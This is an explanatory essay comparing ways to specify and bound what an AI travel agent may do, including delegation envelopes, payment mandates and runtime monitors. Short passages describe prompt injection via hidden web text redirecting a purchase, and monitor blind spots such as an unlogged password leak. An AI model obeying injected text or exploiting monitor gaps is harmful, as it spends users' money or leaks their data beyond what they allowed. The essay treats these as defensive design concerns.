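If there is a 70 per cent chance that the agent has read "leave" correctly, and nothing else about the meaning is in doubt, the gap in meaning is 0.3. They also offer a version that measures the expected cost of closing the gap. The largest gap determines what the agent should do next. Their main hypothesis is that closing the gaps helps more than longer reasoning when the gaps are large, and that longer reasoning helps more when they are small. The Lyon trip fits this, because however long the agent thinks about timetables, it won't learn which preference the traveller would give up first.

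### The record for the Lyon trip

The paper's own example is an employee whose meeting has moved. Adapted to the Lyon trip, the record could look like this. Most of the last three parts is invented, because the request doesn't cover them:

```yaml
meaning:
  goal: at the meeting in Lyon by 9:00 on Tuesday
  hard_constraints:
    - total spending is at most 400 euros
    - other bookings stay unchanged
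  preferences: [train, home on Monday night, leave after 6:00]
  if_unclear:
    meaning_of_leave: ask
    order_of_preferences: ask
evidence:
  accepted_sources:
    - the carrier's own website, less than 15 minutes old
    - the traveller's current bookings
  if_sources_conflict: the carrier's website takes priority
method:
  steps: [read bookings, search, compare, hold seat, ask, buy]
  undo: release the held seat
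authority:
  may_do_alone: [read bookings, search, compare, hold a seat free of charge]
  must_ask_before: [buy a ticket, buy a hotel room]
  everything_else: forbidden
  log: keep for 365 days
```

The delegation envelope is the set of actions that satisfy all four contracts. If A is the set of available actions, and σ, ε, π and ι are the conditions on meaning, evidence, method and authority, the envelope is

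D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}.

The agent may take any action inside the envelope without asking. At the edge it must ask. Outside, it must refer the matter to someone with the authority to decide, or do nothing. The record sorts these three actions as follows:

| Action | Meaning | Evidence | Method | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a free seat on train C | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | May do alone | Inside: hold the seat |
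| Buy the ticket for C for 140 euros | Open until the traveller ranks the preferences | Satisfied | Satisfied once the agent has asked | Must ask first | Edge: ask |
| Exchange the Thursday ticket for option F | Breaks a hard constraint | Satisfied | Not a listed step | Forbidden | Outside: leave the ticket alone |

Holding a seat doesn't commit the traveller to anything, so the agent can do it while it waits for an answer. If the agent had found train C in last week's timetable, even the hold would be outside the envelope, because it would fail the condition on evidence.

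The formula does not define an edge, since an action either belongs to a set or does not. In their example, Armesto and Kolb expect the agent to ask about a fare increase close to the cap. But their record lets the agent act alone up to 200 (it gives no currency) and requires it to escalate above that, with no range in between. The Lyon record avoids this problem with a separate list of actions the agent must ask about.

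A second version of the envelope allows for uncertainty. It includes an action if the probability that all four conditions hold is at least α(R(a)), where R(a) is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. If the agent is 97 per cent sure of each condition and the four are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.97⁴, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.8 for holding a seat and 0.95 for buying a non-refundable ticket, the agent may hold the seat but not buy the ticket. Somebody has to set the thresholds, and an agent that overestimates its probabilities would meet them too easily.

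### Steps that are permitted only separately

An organisation may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbid anyone to do both for the same payment, so that a second person acts as a safeguard. Two steps that are each permitted can therefore form a forbidden sequence. Similarly, the Lyon agent might have permission to read the traveller's calendar and to write to hotels. If it reads the calendar and then writes to a hotel, it could reveal why the traveller is coming.

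Armesto and Kolb therefore define a separate envelope for sequences:

D\* = {(a₁, …, a_k) : every a_j ∈ D_j, and G(a₁, …, a_k)}

G tests the whole sequence, including the order of steps, the separation of duties, accumulated risk and whether the agent can still undo what it has done. D_j is the envelope at step j, and it can change between steps. For example, buying the ticket for train C is not permitted at noon but is permitted once the traveller agrees. Temporal logic could express much of G, although the paper does not specify a language for it.

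The paper also proves that tightening a contract can only shrink the envelope. If the traveller lowers the limit from 400 to 300 euros, no new action becomes permitted. The proof assumes that the available actions stay the same, so the result no longer applies if somebody connects the agent to a new booking tool.

### Weaknesses in the proposal

Armesto and Kolb propose an experiment but do not report running one. It would change a single contract while leaving the task looking the same, for example by replacing a current document with an outdated one. It would then compare an ordinary agent, the same agent with more time to reason, and agents with written contracts. Until somebody runs such a test, the claim that records help more than extra reasoning remains a hypothesis. Both authors disclose that they are executives of a company that develops two of the systems they mention as illustrations.

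Their sample record also shows how easily such a record can go wrong. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the fare difference is at most 200 and the cabin stays the same. It must escalate if the trip is international, the difference is more than 200 or there is a visa risk. A domestic flight within the fare limit but in a different cabin, with no visa risk, meets neither condition. The definition of the envelope doesn't allow the agent to book it, but a program that tested only the escalation condition would. The condition for acting alone also doesn't mention the type of action. The paper says that the agent may hold a fare but not buy a ticket, but the record indicates this only by ending its list of steps with the hold.

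Several fields contain prose that a program cannot evaluate. "Visa risk" has no definition, and the rule for conflicting sources is a short phrase. The Lyon record has the same weakness, since an ordinary program could compare 140 with 400 but could not tell when two sources conflict. Armesto and Kolb accept that the record will not be fully formal, and argue that it is useful because it makes unresolved questions visible. This is true of an empty field, but a field with a vague phrase in it looks settled, so a reader may not notice the question.

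One of their proposed measures, stability, could expose vague wording. For two wordings that should mean the same thing, stability is 1 minus the share of actions that only one of them permits. If one wording permits the agent to buy A, B or C and the other permits only B or C, they differ on one action out of three, so the stability is 2/3.

### Three other designs

Other recent proposals cover parts of the same ground. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) defines a seven-part intent, *Prism* (Binard and Kljajević, 2025) a small language for agent behaviour, and *IDL* (Feng, 2026) the Intent Description Language. None of them has a field for ranking a user's preferences.

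| Proposal | What it describes | Where authority appears | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Shah | A user's request | A reference to a separate record | Draft 0.8 of a proposed architecture, with no large-scale test |
| Binard and Kljajević | What an agent does in each situation | The list of actions that the author declares | Worked examples, with no experiment |
| Feng | An agent's abilities and limits | Limits that the agent declares for itself | First version of an individual internet-draft, due to expire in January 2027 |

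Sharma and Shah define an intent as a goal, constraints, authority, applicable rules, context, success criteria and time requirements. Nobody may alter the original intent, so each new interpretation becomes a separate version. In their sample record, a program could directly check the limits on cost, region and response time. The goal is an English sentence with a hash, a short code computed from the text. The hash can be used to check whether the wording has changed, but not whether the agent has understood it. Sharma and Shah leave a formal language for intents to future work. They also leave open how to translate permission to "read project logs" into the exact files and network connections a computer should allow.

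A Prism expression uses a condition to choose between two actions. For the Lyon trip, an author might write:

```
(lte (price trainC) 400)[Action] (buy trainC) askTraveller
```

The agent buys the ticket if the price is at most 400 and otherwise asks the traveller. An agent confined to such expressions can take only actions that the author has declared, which makes its behaviour easy to inspect. But Prism's core has no construct for a goal, so the expression, like the two-line script for train C, offers no alternative if the train sells out. Not all of Prism's examples seem to have been run through a checker, since the one about monitoring patients compares heart rates with `gtTemp`, which only the thermostat example declares.

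The Intent Description Language describes the agent rather than the request, despite its name. Feng's example is a travel planner that declares it can search, reserve, book and cancel on one customer's account, for up to 1,000 dollars. This declaration grants no authority. The agent may do only what the declaration, the permissions of its verified identity and any outside rules all allow, and the most restrictive limit applies. For the Lyon traveller, the 400-euro limit would override the planner's higher one. The planner's declaration covers cancelling the Thursday ticket, so the ban on changing other bookings has to be set elsewhere. A program that does not recognise a declared limit must treat the action as outside the limits. The draft defines no binding file format, so two programs could follow it and still be unable to read each other's descriptions.

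### Intents in network management

Network engineers also use "intent" as a technical term. RFC 9315, a 2022 document from the Internet Research Task Force, defines it as a set of operational goals and outcomes that doesn't specify how to achieve them. An operator might ask for video calls between two offices to stay below a certain delay and let the network's software choose the routes. The document is informational and defines concepts but no file format. It pairs fulfilment, which turns the intent into device settings, with assurance, which keeps checking whether the network complies.

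In the machine-readable model published by the TM Forum, an association of telecommunications companies, an intent contains expectations, and the system that accepts it reports to the intent's owner on whether it is meeting them. A breach of a network intent therefore leads to a correction or a report. This suits conditions such as delay, which the network can correct afterwards, but it would be too late if an agent had already bought a non-refundable ticket.

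### Mandates for agent payments

Payment systems can refuse a purchase before it happens. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, lets a shop and a card provider check whether an agent has permission to buy something. Working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, are now continuing the work to standardise it.

The original version of AP2 had an "intent mandate", a signed record of the conditions under which an agent could buy something while the user was away. Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, a code library for that version, includes a yes-or-no field that determines whether the agent needs further approval once those conditions are met. Version 0.2 of AP2 replaces the intent mandate with two "open" mandates. An open checkout mandate limits what the agent may buy and from whom, and an open payment mandate limits how it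 may pay. A "closed" mandate authorises a single order.

For the Lyon trip, the main conditions in the two open mandates might be:

```json
[
  {"type": "checkout.line_items",
   "items": [{"id": "journey", "quantity": 1, "acceptable_items": [
     {"id": "train-c", "title": "Train, Tuesday 05:10"},
     {"id": "flight-a", "title": "Flight, Tuesday 06:30"}]}]},
  {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 40000}
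]
```

The maximum is in cents. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase in the traveller's absence works like this:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. A trusted program that contains no language model shows them to the traveller, obtains consent and produces the signed versions. The signature belongs to the traveller or to the company that provides the agent.
2. The agent puts together an order, and the railway signs its contents.
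3. The agent signs closed mandates for that order with its own key.
4. The card provider checks the payment mandates and releases a payment credential. The railway checks the checkout mandates before it completes the order.
5. The railway and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The checks must run in ordinary deterministic code, even if the railway uses a language model to talk to the agent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, such as hidden text on a web page that takes control of an agent. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker. Hidden text could still persuade the Lyon agent to buy flight A instead of train C, but the railway would have to refuse an order for option F because the mandate does not list it.

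When a check fails, the agent receives one of four errors:

| Error | Cause | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| `invalid_credential` | The mandate fails verification | The purchase ends |
| `invalid_mandate` | The mandate does not authorise this action | The purchase ends |
| `unresolved_constraint` | The checker does not know a condition or cannot confirm that the order meets it | The user may approve the order directly |
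| `mandates_not_supported` | The checker does not accept mandates for this action | The user may buy in the ordinary way |

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the traveller approved and what each party saw. AP2 leaves the dispute procedure to others.

The mandates cover only part of the request. They have no condition for arrival time, so the agent has to list acceptable journeys individually. They also cannot express a preference for C over A. If the railway allowed a free exchange of the Thursday ticket without a checkout, no mandate would apply. Developers can add new types of condition, but every checker must treat an unfamiliar type as failing, so a new "arrive by" condition would be useful only with carriers that had implemented it.

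Option B is awkward because its train and hotel room come from different sellers, and the rule for matching items does not support splitting one checkout mandate across several orders. The traveller could sign separate mandates with limits of 220 and 90 euros, but two mandates that each repeated the 400-euro limit would allow 800 euros in total. A budget condition would not prevent this, because it keeps a running total only for payments under the same mandate.

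The units are also easy to confuse. AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but a short example beside the definition uses 100.50. The budget condition has no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00 dollars. The traveller's limit would therefore be 40000 in the amount range and apparently 400.00 in the budget condition, and mixing them up would change the limit a hundredfold.

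The protection also depends on where the agent shops. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents with shops, mandates apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them, and a session set up to use them must keep to that procedure. An agent that had the traveller's card number could still buy a ticket from a shop that doesn't support mandates. AP2 provides sample programs for card payments, another payment protocol and Android phones, but no figures on real purchases, so its documentation does not show how well mandates work in use.

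### Checking an agent like a program

Barke and Murali (2026) argue in *Agents as Software* that researchers should treat the scattered parts of an agent, such as its prompts, tools and memory, as one program and check it with methods from programming languages. Some checks can run before the agent starts. For example, a check could catch a prompt that tells an agent to issue refunds even though none of its tools can show whether the customer has returned the item.

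Other checks run while the agent works. In the main example, an agent looks up an order, checks the rules on returns and tries to issue a refund. The monitor blocks the refund because the customer has not sent the item back, and the agent then asks for confirmation of the return. The monitor keeps a list of established facts with their sources, so it can reject facts that are too old. This would implement much of the evidence contract.

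Barke and Murali also describe ways a monitor can fail. If its log records only emails the agent reads and sends, it will miss a password the agent leaks between those steps. A safer design forbids everything the specification does not list, as the last part of the Lyon record does. Two logs of the same run can also lead to different verdicts. Suppose nobody may hold a seat twice without releasing it first, and the agent hands a seat it holds to a second agent that will pay. The run is valid if the log records the release before the handover, but breaks the rule if the log records it after the second agent has finished.

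The essay is a research agenda and reports no experiment. It separates possible specifications that are already common in related research, such as budget limits and permissions, from the authors' own extensions and speculation, which include a rule that an agent must abandon a belief once evidence contradicts it. Checks on authority therefore seem closer to practical use than checks on how an agent handles evidence.

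### Who fills in the record

Users may not fill in records like these. The Lyon request takes two sentences, while the record has four parts and needs details such as how old a timetable may be. The professionals who tried U-Define often left its preferences blank, although that system had much less to fill in. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that too many requirements could make a system unusable or move the work to reviewers.

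The traveller does not have to write most of it, however. The request already supplies the goal, the two hard constraints and the three preferences. An employer or the agent's developer could write the parts on evidence and method and the default limits on authority once, then reuse them for every trip. Organisations already delegate this way by approving a general rule instead of each decision. The traveller would then only have to answer the two questions about "leave" and the order of preferences, and approve the purchase.

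Repeated failures can also reveal missing conditions. Barke and Murali propose that a program search records of past runs and suggest new conditions for a person to review. If several travellers had complained about exchanged tickets, for example, it might suggest protecting existing bookings by default. This would help only after some travellers had lost their tickets.

In the payment protocol, the agent drafts the mandate and the user approves it. This saves the user from writing it, but the user has to notice any mistakes. In the studies of temporal logic, people often accepted wrong specifications, though a list of two journeys and a price is much easier to judge than a formula. The full Lyon record would be harder to review, and a traveller might approve it without reading it. Armesto and Kolb suggest measuring the burden of review in seconds per authorised action, but have not yet done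 so.
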